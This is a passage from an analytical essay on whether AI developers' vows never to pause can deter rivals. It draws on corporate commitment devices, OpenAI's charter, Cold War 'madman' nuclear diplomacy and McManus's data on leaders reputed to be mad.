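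Debt can also commit a company to continuing, but only if a pause would cut the revenue it needs to pay the interest. A company that borrows $100 billion at 6 per cent owes $500 million a month in interest whether or not it pauses. In a 1986 model, James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed that debt can make a firm more aggressive, because shareholders keep the gains from taking risks while lenders share the losses. But debt may encourage rivals rather than deter them. Judith Chevalier's 1995 study of American supermarkets found that when a chain took on heavy debt in a buyout, rivals became more likely to open and expand shops nearby, presumably because they expected a weaker competitor.

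Companies also pay for the option to pull out. Meta leased its Louisiana data centre for an initial four years and promised the owners a capped payment if it left and the site had lost value. A lease with no exit would better serve a company that wanted to look unable to stop.

A contract binds a company only as long as someone who benefits from it insists on enforcing it. OpenAI once had an agreement with Microsoft that limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology after the arrival of AGI, but the two companies negotiated that clause away (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If an AI company paid a supplier to hold it to a vow never to pause, the two could likewise agree to drop the arrangement, and a rival that had relied on it would have no say. To make the vow believable, the company would need a partner who would lose heavily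 from a pause and refuse any compensation.

The credibility of a public vow depends on who can punish the speaker. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back in four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). This shows that employees and investors can overturn a decision that a board has the formal power to make, though the dispute was not over a pause. Anthropic's outside shareholders have less power. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can appoint most of the directors. Investors who disliked a pause could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. Anthropic soon used this freedom to delay its next training run by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s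 Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

Governments find it hard to bind themselves through law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but any later president can revoke it. Even a permanent ban on regulation would remove only one of the authorities that might force a company to stop.

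Antitrust law may do more to obstruct a pause, although it wasn't designed to. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Antitrust law allows a company to pause alone but threatens companies that agree to pause together. This makes a conditional commitment, a binding promise to pause if and only if others do, riskier than an unconditional pause.

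### Whether any competitor gave way

Some small companies did leave the frontier. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but its chief executive and most of its staff moved to Microsoft in March 2024. Adept, whose leaders joined Amazon that June, said that building its own general models would have required too much attention to fundraising. Both companies retreated before Stargate and seem to have been responding to the general cost of competing, so neither case shows that a rival's announcement drove it out. They do fit the contest model, in which a competitor with little money may drop out while richer ones carry on.

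The larger companies kept spending. Three days after the Stargate announcement, Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend $60 to 65 billion in 2025, well above the previous year's total. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, which provided more money for AI. OpenAI abandoned video generation, but Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that it did so to concentrate on its core text models, which Brockman expects to lead to AGI. OpenAI also ruled out listing its shares in 2026, which may have helped Anthropic, but it cited safety as the reason (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*).

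OpenAI's founding is more direct evidence that a leader who seems unstoppable attracts competitors. In a 2015 email reproduced in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman took AI's inevitability as a reason to enter the race, and he and Musk then helped to found OpenAI. Anthropic later became a determined rival to OpenAI, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without their rivalry.

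Still, rising budgets do not prove that the companies provoked each other. If several companies expect huge demand for AI, all of them will spend more even if they ignore one another. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data-centre spending for its financial year before the Stargate announcement. In early 2026, rivals raised their forecasts within weeks of OpenAI's headline figures coming down, which suggests that their own view of the market mattered a good deal. Christensen and Caves could compare many projects with and without surprise announcements by rivals. Frontier AI has too few companies for such a comparison, and they share suppliers and investors. An announcement by one company may also reveal good news about the technology, which would lead the others to invest even if they had no fear of losing.

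### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the opposite vow in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

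Such a promise could make a race safer. A leader that expected its pursuer to stop near the end would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and a pursuer that cared about the outcome would still have a part in it. Rivals would also have reason to invest in safety, because only a safety-conscious project would qualify for help. But a company might hurry to become the project that the others assist.

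But the wording left OpenAI a lot of freedom. It did not specify who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how likely it was to succeed, and it set no penalty if OpenAI refused to stop, so a rival could not safely count on OpenAI's help.

The promise appears to have lapsed in practice, although OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise, an omission Euronews (2026) noticed when it compared the document with the charter. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work in its public policy agenda. However, *Our principles* does not say that it replaces the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website that month.

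The April principles contain a milder substitute. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a joint pause, but it sets no trigger for one and does not require OpenAI to give up its place in the race. Under another principle, adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder pointed out. By 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was calling for limits on superintelligence while also arguing that "competition drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, which OpenAI could use to justify not standing aside.

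A promise is harder to drop if an outsider can enforce it. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated concessions on safety, the use of its charitable assets and keeping the company in the state. OpenAI would have to answer to a public official if it broke those terms. No outsider had negotiated the promise to stop and assist, so OpenAI could leave it out of its new principles without asking anyone.

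## Cold War leaders who tried to seem irrational

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an incumbent benefits if its rivals slightly doubt its sanity. Some Cold War leaders deliberately tried to create that doubt. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it, but it becomes more believable if the leader might not care or might not stop to think. The madman strategy means trying to win concessions by seeming irrational enough to carry out a threat that would also hurt oneself.

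### The logic of seeming mad

Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it is sometimes wise to pretend to be mad. The modern version of the idea comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst of nuclear strategy who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he gave public lectures in Boston on threats and bargaining. In one of them, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), he described a victim who chooses whether to resist or comply, and a threatener who then chooses whether to accept the result or punish the victim. Punishing the victim usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt that it will happen. The threatener has to make the threat plausible enough to work.

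If a war would be 100 times as bad for the victim as giving in, the victim should give in once the chance of war exceeds 1 per cent. In another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg described two reputations that could create such a chance, as McManus recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. One is for unpredictability, which leads the victim to believe that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is for unusual preferences. Such a blackmailer reasons well but doesn't mind war, or will accept nothing short of total victory.

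Unpredictability can also weaken a threat. The victim gives in to make war less likely, so by the same arithmetic, a blackmailer who is 3 per cent likely to attack whatever the victim does gives no reason to comply. A madman who wants concessions must look dangerous when refused and safe when obeyed, which is hard if he seems likely to do anything.

Schelling agreed with Ellsberg that rationality can be a handicap in some conflicts. He gave the example of mental patients who get their way because others believe their threats of suicide. Herman Kahn wrote of the "rationality of irrationality" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and gave an extreme example, an imaginary Doomsday Machine. This was a computer wired to bombs that would destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. An enemy could not doubt the threat, because no one could call it off. Kahn rejected the machine because,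 with no one able to stop it, a single error or miscalculation could kill everyone.

Ellsberg didn't recommend the strategy to American presidents. In a letter to the Harvard *Crimson* in April 1959, he insisted that the lectures were abstract analysis and that he had drawn no policy conclusions about the Berlin crisis then under way. He later told McManus that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

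To judge whether a leader's attempt to seem irrational worked, it helps to ask whether the target noticed the signal, believed it, and gave way, and what harm the attempt did later.

### Eisenhower's hints over Korea

Richard Nixon thought he had already seen nuclear threats succeed. He was Dwight Eisenhower's vice president in 1953, when the Korean War armistice talks were stuck over prisoners who refused to go home. On 21 May, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles met the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and, according to Dulles's notes, warned that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion", which might extend the area of the conflict. Dulles assumed that Nehru would tell the Chinese. The two sides settled the prisoner question on 8 June and signed an armistice on 27 July.

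The warning became more explicit in later accounts. In 1956, *Life* magazine published a story in which Dulles claimed to have given Beijing an unmistakable nuclear warning. In February 1965, Eisenhower told President Lyndon Johnson that he had sent Nehru word that America would use nuclear weapons against China, and that he believed this had played a decisive part in ending the war. The State Department then checked Eisenhower's claim and found "no documentary support in such specific terms", although it did find signals to Nehru and to the Soviet foreign minister that they could conceivably have read as such a warning (Burr and Kimball, 2015).

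It is therefore uncertain whether China ever received a nuclear threat through Nehru. If it did, it had good reason to take the threat seriously, because the United States had used atomic bombs eight years earlier and was far stronger than the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The warning cannot explain why the talks began to move, because China made its first major concession on prisoners on 30 March, weeks after Stalin's death and well before the meeting in New Delhi. It may have hurried the final settlement, and the prisoner agreement did come only 18 days after Dulles spoke, which supports Eisenhower's account. But Burr and Kimball conclude that other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong.

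Eisenhower also did nothing to appear mad. If his hints worked, it was because he was a cautious general with overwhelming force who suggested that he might use more of it. The episode's main harm came later, because Nixon concluded from it that nuclear threats could end a war in Asia. He took office in 1969 with that belief, but by then the Soviet Union had achieved rough strategic parity, as the State Department (2011) noted when publishing its records of the period.

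### Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi

The phrase "madman theory" comes from a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's White House chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon saying he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe "I might do anything to stop the war". Aides would let slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. The North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be "in Paris in two days begging for peace".

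A memoir is weak evidence for a private conversation ten years earlier, but a declassified memorandum supports the gist of the account. In August 1972, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think "we might be 'crazy'". Burr and Kimball, who published the memorandum, add that few discussions this explicit have come to light.

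Nixon and Kissinger did not expect to win the war outright, according to the publisher's description of Burr and Kimball's book *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*. They wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South when the Americans left, which would give the South Vietnamese government a chance to survive for a few years. They also hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring Hanoi. Nixon told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that Moscow supplied 85 per cent of North Vietnam's weapons (Burr and Kimball, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, 2002).

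Within a week of the inauguration, the White House began looking for ways to frighten Hanoi. Military planners suggested sending experts in chemical, biological and radiological weapons on a conspicuous visit to the Far East, while diplomats hinted at a "technical escalation" of the war. Kissinger asked for something less risky. In March, American aircraft began secretly bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. From May, navy pilots practised laying mines in Subic Bay in the Philippines, in the hope that Hanoi would expect them to mine its main port, Haiphong.

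The mining exercise failed to intimidate Hanoi, but it alarmed people in Washington. Two investigators for the US Senate learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay, and they suspected a coming escalation. An officer assured them that the exercise was routine. A senior senator soon warned the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, about the danger of widening the war.

Nixon had meanwhile set a deadline of 1 November. On 15 July he asked Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi, to deliver an unwritten warning that he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris talks had produced no solution by then. In August he told Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, that he did not make idle threats, presumably expecting the remark to reach Hanoi. On 27 September he made a prearranged call to Kissinger during a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly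 Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to hear that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

The plan behind the deadline, code-named Duck Hook, began in July as a proposal to mine Haiphong. By October it also included bombing cities and industry. A paper of 13 September listed nuclear attacks on two railway lines to China and a "clean nuclear interdiction" of three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper.

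Nixon dropped the plan in October. Laird had warned him that a similar plan drawn up by the military could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and kill many civilians, while disrupting North Vietnam's supplies only temporarily. Opponents of the war had also called huge demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November. Nixon feared that bombing in early November would provoke a "massive adverse reaction", and asked whether the attack could come before the first protest. Kissinger said it could but advised against it, because striking before the deadline would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". He evidently saw that even a leader trying to seem irrational needs the target to trust his deadlines.

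### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Instead of the attack, Nixon ordered a secret worldwide alert that lasted from 13 to 30 October. The air force stopped training flights so that more bombers could stand ready on the ground, units kept radio silence, and the navy was told to keep as many missile submarines at sea as it could. American warships moved into the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan and followed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. In the last days of the alert, nuclear-armed B-52 bombers took off.

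Historians describe those flights differently. Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes 18 B-52s racing from the western United States towards the Soviet border on 27 October. According to the order that Burr and Kimball published in 2002, the crews were to orbit over eastern Alaska. The flights were dangerous either way, but circling over American territory is a milder signal than heading for Soviet airspace.

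The White House wanted the alert to worry Soviet leaders without frightening them. Laird's commanders were told to take actions "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening. A week into the alert, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had detected it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his meeting of 20 October.

American intelligence agencies looked for reactions. The table draws on the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969).

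| American action | What the agencies saw | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three warships sent to the Gulf of Aden | Two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned back on 21 October | The killing of Somalia's president on 15 October and a coup there on 21 October |
| Naval operations in the Sea of Japan | More Soviet activity, and a Soviet warship following two American destroyers | Routine interest in ships close to the Soviet coast |
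| Naval movements in the eastern Mediterranean | Closer Soviet surveillance | A NATO exercise during which the surveillance had begun |
| The worldwide alert as a whole | No general Soviet alert, and normal activity by the rocket troops and ground forces | None needed |

The CIA found only one activity that seemed clearly related to the alert, and censors have blacked out what it was. The agency saw no "acute concern" among the Soviets and no trace of the alert in their press or diplomacy. The Soviet navy certainly noticed American ships but may never have connected them with bombers in Alaska or a deadline in Vietnam. Burr and Kimball have found no sign of the alert in Soviet memoirs.

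Kissinger briefly thought the signal had got through. On 17 October, Dobrynin asked to see Nixon, and Haldeman's diary shows that Kissinger hoped for a "big break" on Vietnam. But Dobrynin wanted to deliver a message about arms control and Soviet-American relations, according to the source note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A supporter of the strategy could still argue that the alert made Soviet leaders more willing to talk, although the two governments had been discussing arms negotiations for months.

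Soviet leaders also had little reason to think that Nixon was mad. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin, June 11, 1969*, Kissinger (1969) told Nixon that Dobrynin had opened the meeting by praising the administration's "deliberateness and precision". A month later, Kissinger hinted to Dobrynin that Washington might need "other alternatives" if Hanoi kept obstructing the talks. But Dobrynin's report to the Soviet leadership, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin* (1969), shows that Kissinger spent much of the same conversation describing Nixon as a realist who would let nothing drag him into a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Kissinger said instead that Mao was impossible to judge by rational logic. Nixon wanted a summit and an arms treaty, and it was hard to seem irrational to Dobrynin while also presenting himself as a reliable partner.

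Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris. The Los Angeles Times, in *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*, suggested that the Soviets may not have noticed, may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon supposed. In the last case, even a perfectly convincing threat would have failed. Hanoi had also endured more than three years of American bombing under Johnson, so the prospect of more was not new.

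The deadline of 1 November passed without an attack. The public did not know about the ultimatum, so backing down did Nixon no immediate harm at home. But the secrecy also meant that he had not tied his hands, in Fearon's terms. If he had announced the deadline, backing down would have embarrassed him, and Hanoi would have had more reason to believe the threat. He would also have given the protesters a date to organise around.

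The alert created its own dangers, partly because it was due to overlap with an annual exercise, High Heels, in which commanders practised sending orders to use nuclear weapons. An intelligence official warned that the Soviets might intercept such an order while watching real American forces prepare for action. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon scaled back the exercise instead. According to the abstract of *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003), officers also resisted or ignored some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he intended, to suit their own organisations. The paper calls the result "the worst of all worlds", both ineffective and dangerous. Because of the officers' changes, the movements Soviet analysts could observe would have partly reflected the American military's habits rather than Nixon's intentions.

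### The case for Nixon's strategy

A defender of the strategy can fairly argue that Nixon never really tried it in 1969, so its failure is weak evidence of what a more frightening performance would have achieved. He cancelled the attack that would have proved he meant what he said, and replaced it with an alert that his own government had designed not to threaten anyone. But most leaders who tried to seem mad would face the same kinds of constraints that made him timid. His defence secretary objected, the public might have revolted, and the White House did not want to start the war it was hinting at.

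Defenders can also point to 1972. Nixon mined Haiphong that May, and Moscow still held its planned summit with him. He bombed Hanoi heavily in December, and the United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973. But by then North Vietnam was responding to actual bombs and mines, which a president who seemed sane could also have used. The agreement also let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, although Nixon had demanded in 1969 that they leave.

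The alert may not have been about Vietnam. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. One possibility they raised is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, with which the Soviet Union had fought border clashes that year. No strike came, but the alert may not be the reason, because the Soviet and Chinese prime ministers had already met in September to calm the dispute, and border talks opened on 20 October.

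The evidence for the Vietnam explanation seems stronger. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records Kissinger saying he had "signal-type activity" going on around the world to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam. The instructions that launched the alert also mentioned 1 November, the date in the ultimatum. Still, General Earle Wheeler, the highest-ranking American officer, complained afterwards that he couldn't measure the operation's success because its objectives were "unknown". If Wheeler couldn't tell what the alert was for, Moscow could hardly have known what concession would satisfy Nixon.

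### Khrushchev's missiles

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader from 1953 to 1964, frightened his opponents far more than Nixon did. He had learned about nuclear threats in much the same way as Nixon. In November 1956, while Britain and France were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, Moscow sent them letters hinting at rocket attacks. They accepted a ceasefire the next day. American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered much more, but Khrushchev believed his threat had worked.

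After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but the country had only a handful that could reach the United States. On 27 November 1958, he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. If they stayed, he would sign a treaty giving East Germany control of the access routes. East Germany might then try to close them, forcing the Western powers to choose between abandoning the city and risking war.

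Washington believed much of this signaling. American intelligence had projected that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". Western leaders also worried about Khrushchev's temper, and McManus uses him as an example of a leader who seemed to his opponents not to weigh consequences over Berlin. Yet Western leaders doubted that he would start a nuclear war. McManus cites Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that neither Khrushchev nor Nixon could persuade opponents that he was mad enough to carry out a nuclear threat.

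The West did not leave Berlin. Khrushchev let his first deadline lapse in 1959 and received an invitation to tour the United States that autumn. In June 1961 he gave Kennedy a new deadline of the end of that year. Kennedy responded in July by asking Congress for a larger army and another $3.25 billion for defence. In August, East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its people from escaping to the West but left Western troops where they were.

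By then, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. In September 1961, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October. Four days later, Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, announced that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. The speech came too late to have caused Khrushchev's retreat, but it made his bluff public.

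The bluff left the Soviet Union facing a much stronger opponent. The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines to carry Polaris missiles. Khrushchev's boasts gave supporters of this build-up their best argument when it began, but pressure from Congress and the air force kept Kennedy's government building after it knew that the missile gap did not exist. In 1962, Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked, and brought the world close to nuclear war. His colleagues removed him two years later, citing recklessness among other complaints.

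On the most favourable reading of Khrushchev's record, bluffing protected a weak country until it could become strong. It also brought him meetings with two American presidents, and the Cuban crisis ended with the United States promising not to invade the island and secretly agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey. These gains were much smaller than he had demanded, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the 1960s catching up with an American arsenal that his boasts had helped to justify.

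Khrushchev mainly exaggerated Soviet capabilities, so his bluff resembles the message "we will win anyway" more than "we will not pause". An AI company could make the same mistake by hinting at a secret model far ahead of its rivals' models. Rivals who believed the hint might spend more, and the company would then face better-funded competitors when its next release fell short of what it had hinted.

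### Refusing to stop

Nixon threatened to do something terrible unless Hanoi met his demands by a certain date. Carrying out the threat required him to give a dreadful order, and Hanoi could see when the deadline passed and he hadn't acted. A threat never to pause AI development is easier to believe because the developer only has to continue what it is already doing. The developer also doesn't need to seem irrational, because racing is profitable until something goes wrong.

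But such a vow gives the target less reason to obey. Hanoi could have expected to avoid the attack by making the concessions Nixon wanted. A rival that drops out of an AI race is no safer unless the leader then slows down, so it resembles a victim in Ellsberg's game whose blackmailer may strike whether or not the victim complies.

Nixon could also call off his alert after 18 days and let the ultimatum lapse in secret, but a vow never to pause is useful only if rivals know about it and it lasts for years. A laboratory would come closer to Nixon's threat if it threatened to abandon its safety tests unless its competitors withdrew. It would then be threatening a new danger, and it could offer to keep testing if a competitor complied.

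## Whether leaders thought to be mad get their way

Nixon and Khrushchev gained little by trying to seem irrational, but two famous cases can't show how the strategy does on average. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested it on leaders from around the world between 1986 and 2010. (McManus, a political scientist, later found an error in the data on military strength that affected all the main results. The figures here are the corrected ones.)

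### Counting mad leaders in the news

The madman strategy depends on what others believe about a leader, so McManus measured leaders' reputations, not their mental health. She counted how often news reports applied words such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational" to each leader in each year. Most leaders scored zero. She classed the top 15 per cent of scores above zero as strong reputations for madness and the rest as slight ones.

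She then looked at militarised disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. The first test, of general deterrence, covered whether countries are discouraged from starting disputes, using 62,384 observations, each pairing a possible initiator with a possible target in one year. The second test, of crisis bargaining, used 759 observations of disputes that had already begun and measured whether the target responded with military action of its own. If madness helps a leader coerce others, fewer countries should start disputes with that leader, and fewer should resist when the leader starts one.

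The table converts McManus's estimates into probabilities for a case that would otherwise carry the average risk.

| Leader's reputation for madness | Chance per year that a given country starts a dispute with the leader | Chance that a target resists when the leader starts a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% (not statistically significant) |
| Strong | 6.0% | 59% |

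A strong reputation for madness made matters worse on both tests. When leaders with this reputation were the target, they also responded with force in only about 22 per cent of otherwise average disputes, compared with 42 per cent for leaders with no such reputation.

McManus also found that a leader's reputation for resolve had no significant effect on how often other countries started disputes with that leader. Seeming determined didn't carry the penalty that came with seeming mad, but it didn't deter challengers either. This is relevant to AI because most vows to keep racing express resolve.

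Some leaders did benefit in crises. The next table shows how the chance of resistance changes with the leader's share of the two countries' combined military strength, again starting from 42 per cent.

| Leader's share of combined strength | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% | 53% |
| 90% | 44% | 73% |

A slight reputation for madness has a statistically significant benefit only when the leader's country has less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined strength. So the leaders who gained were militarily weak and thought only slightly mad, and McManus remarks that such people are not usually considered madmen. Even for them, the reputation carried a risk of being targeted. A leader thought slightly mad who faced a country nine times as strong had about a 2.1 per cent chance per year of becoming its target, three times the average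 risk.

### How much the numbers can prove

A ruler who has invaded a neighbour will be called mad and will also face foreign warships, even if the reputation itself has no effect on anyone. To reduce this confounding, McManus used each leader's reputation from the previous year and controlled for the disputes the leader had recently started. When she looked only at pairs of countries that had clashed in the past 15 years, the estimated effect of a strong reputation on being targeted fell by about two fifths but remained statistically significant, as it did in more than two dozen other versions of the test.

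The crisis result is much less secure. Leaders with strong reputations for madness started only about 15 of the disputes in that sample. The harm disappears if reputation is averaged over five years, or if the test leaves out words that appeared inside quotations. It also disappears in disputes where a country was trying to change the status quo, which most resemble Nixon's attempt to extract concessions. It is therefore safer to conclude that such a reputation hasn't been shown to help in crises than that it does harm.

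Threats that worked straight away are also hard to see in these data. If a frightened neighbour gives a mad leader what he wants before anyone moves troops, no dispute may be recorded. A target that doesn't respond with force hasn't necessarily conceded, since a strong country may ignore a weak one. That could explain part of the apparent success of weak leaders.

News reports are an imperfect guide to what governments believe. The highest score for any single year belongs to Abdalá Bucaram, nicknamed "El Loco", who became president of Ecuador in 1996 and lost office within six months, when the country's Congress declared him mentally unfit. Canada's Jean Chrétien and New Zealand's David Lange are also among the thirty leaders with the highest totals, though probably few foreign governments feared an attack from either. Western journalists may also be quicker to call their own countries'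 enemies mad. The deterrence result holds when McManus uses only sources from outside the United States, and when she drops English-speaking Western countries. But a few confrontations strongly influence it, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq is involved in 12 of the 20 most influential observations.

The measure also depends on the search terms. An earlier version of the research, which covered 1986 to 2005 and which LSE published in summary, also included "unpredictable" and "erratic". McManus (2017) still concluded that leaders could not often use perceived madness to great advantage.

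### The missing half of a threat

McManus attributes these results to a failure of assurance. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't". A reputation for madness makes a leader's threat more believable but also makes the implied promise of restraint less believable.

Suppose a target would lose 10 units by fighting now and 3 by conceding. Conceding would leave it weaker, so it would lose 14 in a later war. If the leader is certain to attack anyone who refuses, the target loses 10 by refusing. If it concedes, its expected loss is 3 plus 14 times the chance that the leader attacks later anyway. When that chance is above one half, the target does better to refuse, even though it fully believes the threat.

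McManus and Andrew Kydd found the same problem in a formal model. If a state can still attack after its demand is met, being less afraid of war can make it harder for that state to win concessions peacefully. The crisis results fit this account fairly well, because strong countries are better placed to exploit a concession and they fared worst with a reputation for madness. The deterrence results don't fit, because such a reputation was most dangerous for leaders who were weaker than their challengers. McManus accepts that the support for her explanation is mixed.

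For the same reason, a government far ahead in AI could make its vow to continue entirely believable and still not persuade any rival to drop out.

### Four kinds of madness

People call leaders mad for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a target can trust them afterwards. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus distinguishes between leaders who reason normally but have extreme preferences and leaders who reason about consequences only some of the time or not at all. Either kind of madness may be limited to particular issues and situations or affect everything the leader does.

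| | Extreme preferences | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| On one issue or in some situations | Helpful (Hitler in 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In general | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Muammar Gaddafi) |

A leader who will accept any loss to win one province can credibly threaten a neighbour over it, and the neighbour can give it up without expecting to lose the next one. A leader who loses his temper only when provoked is also fairly safe to appease, but a target may gamble that he'll stay calm. A leader who is mad in general gives the target no reason to concede, because either he will always want more or he may attack on a whim whatever the target does.

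McManus's best example of success is Adolf Hitler's demand in 1938 for the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, complained that September that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad", but after meeting Hitler he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". British officials thought that Hitler calculated sensibly but was extreme about uniting Germans in one country, and some hoped that he would be satisfied once he had done so. Britain and France let him have the territory. In March 1939 Hitler occupied Prague, which the aim of uniting Germans could not explain. He kept his reputation for being willing to fight but lost his reputation for wanting only to unite Germans, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

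These four cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. McManus chose them to fit the categories, and she notes that other factors, including the opponents' resolve, also affected the outcomes. In 1938 Britain was badly prepared for war and might have conceded to a leader who seemed sane.

A vow never to pause AI looks most like an extreme preference on one issue, which is the most promising kind of perceived madness according to the theory. The actor reasons normally but would accept almost any loss for the sake of AI progress, and a rival can predict what it will do. It may be flexible about other issues, such as trade or borders.

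But a rival may not believe that AI is only one issue. Land in Central Europe mattered mainly to nearby countries, while very capable AI could give its owner an advantage in weapons, intelligence and trade at once. A government that vows never to pause and also promises dominance encourages rivals to think it wants power in general. To make its preference look narrow, it would need to show restraint on something they cared about, for example by accepting limits on the military use of its systems.

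The vow also lacks a clear demand. Chamberlain knew what Hitler wanted, but a developer that only says it will carry on hasn't told its rivals what to give up.

### Pacts with mad leaders and sanctions against them

Countries that fear a mad leader sometimes seek the missing assurance through a non-aggression pact, in which states promise not to use force against each other. McManus's scores help to predict which leaders sign these pacts. Between 1986 and 2010, the chance that a pair of countries formed one in a given year was about 0.23 per cent if neither leader had a reputation for madness, 0.29 per cent with a slight reputation and 1.02 per cent with a strong one. The effect was smaller when the threatened country was far away or had more allies to protect it.

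Yinlong Li's explanation is that both sides gain something. The neighbours get a promise of peace, or at least some time, and the leader becomes less isolated and looks less dangerous in general. Poland, for instance, signed a pact with Hitler in 1934 and used the time to look for allies before he invaded in 1939. However, leaders with strong reputations for madness were also more likely to sign defence pacts and agreements to consult each other, so some of the link may reflect a wish for allies of any kind. A signed pact also doesn't prove that either side trusts it.

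This is modest evidence against the claim that nobody will negotiate with an actor who seems dangerous. But a non-aggression pact lets a mad leader pursue his ambitions elsewhere, whereas an agreement to pause would require an AI developer to stop doing what it had vowed to continue. Rivals might have more success asking such a developer for promises about how it will use its systems than asking it to stop building them.

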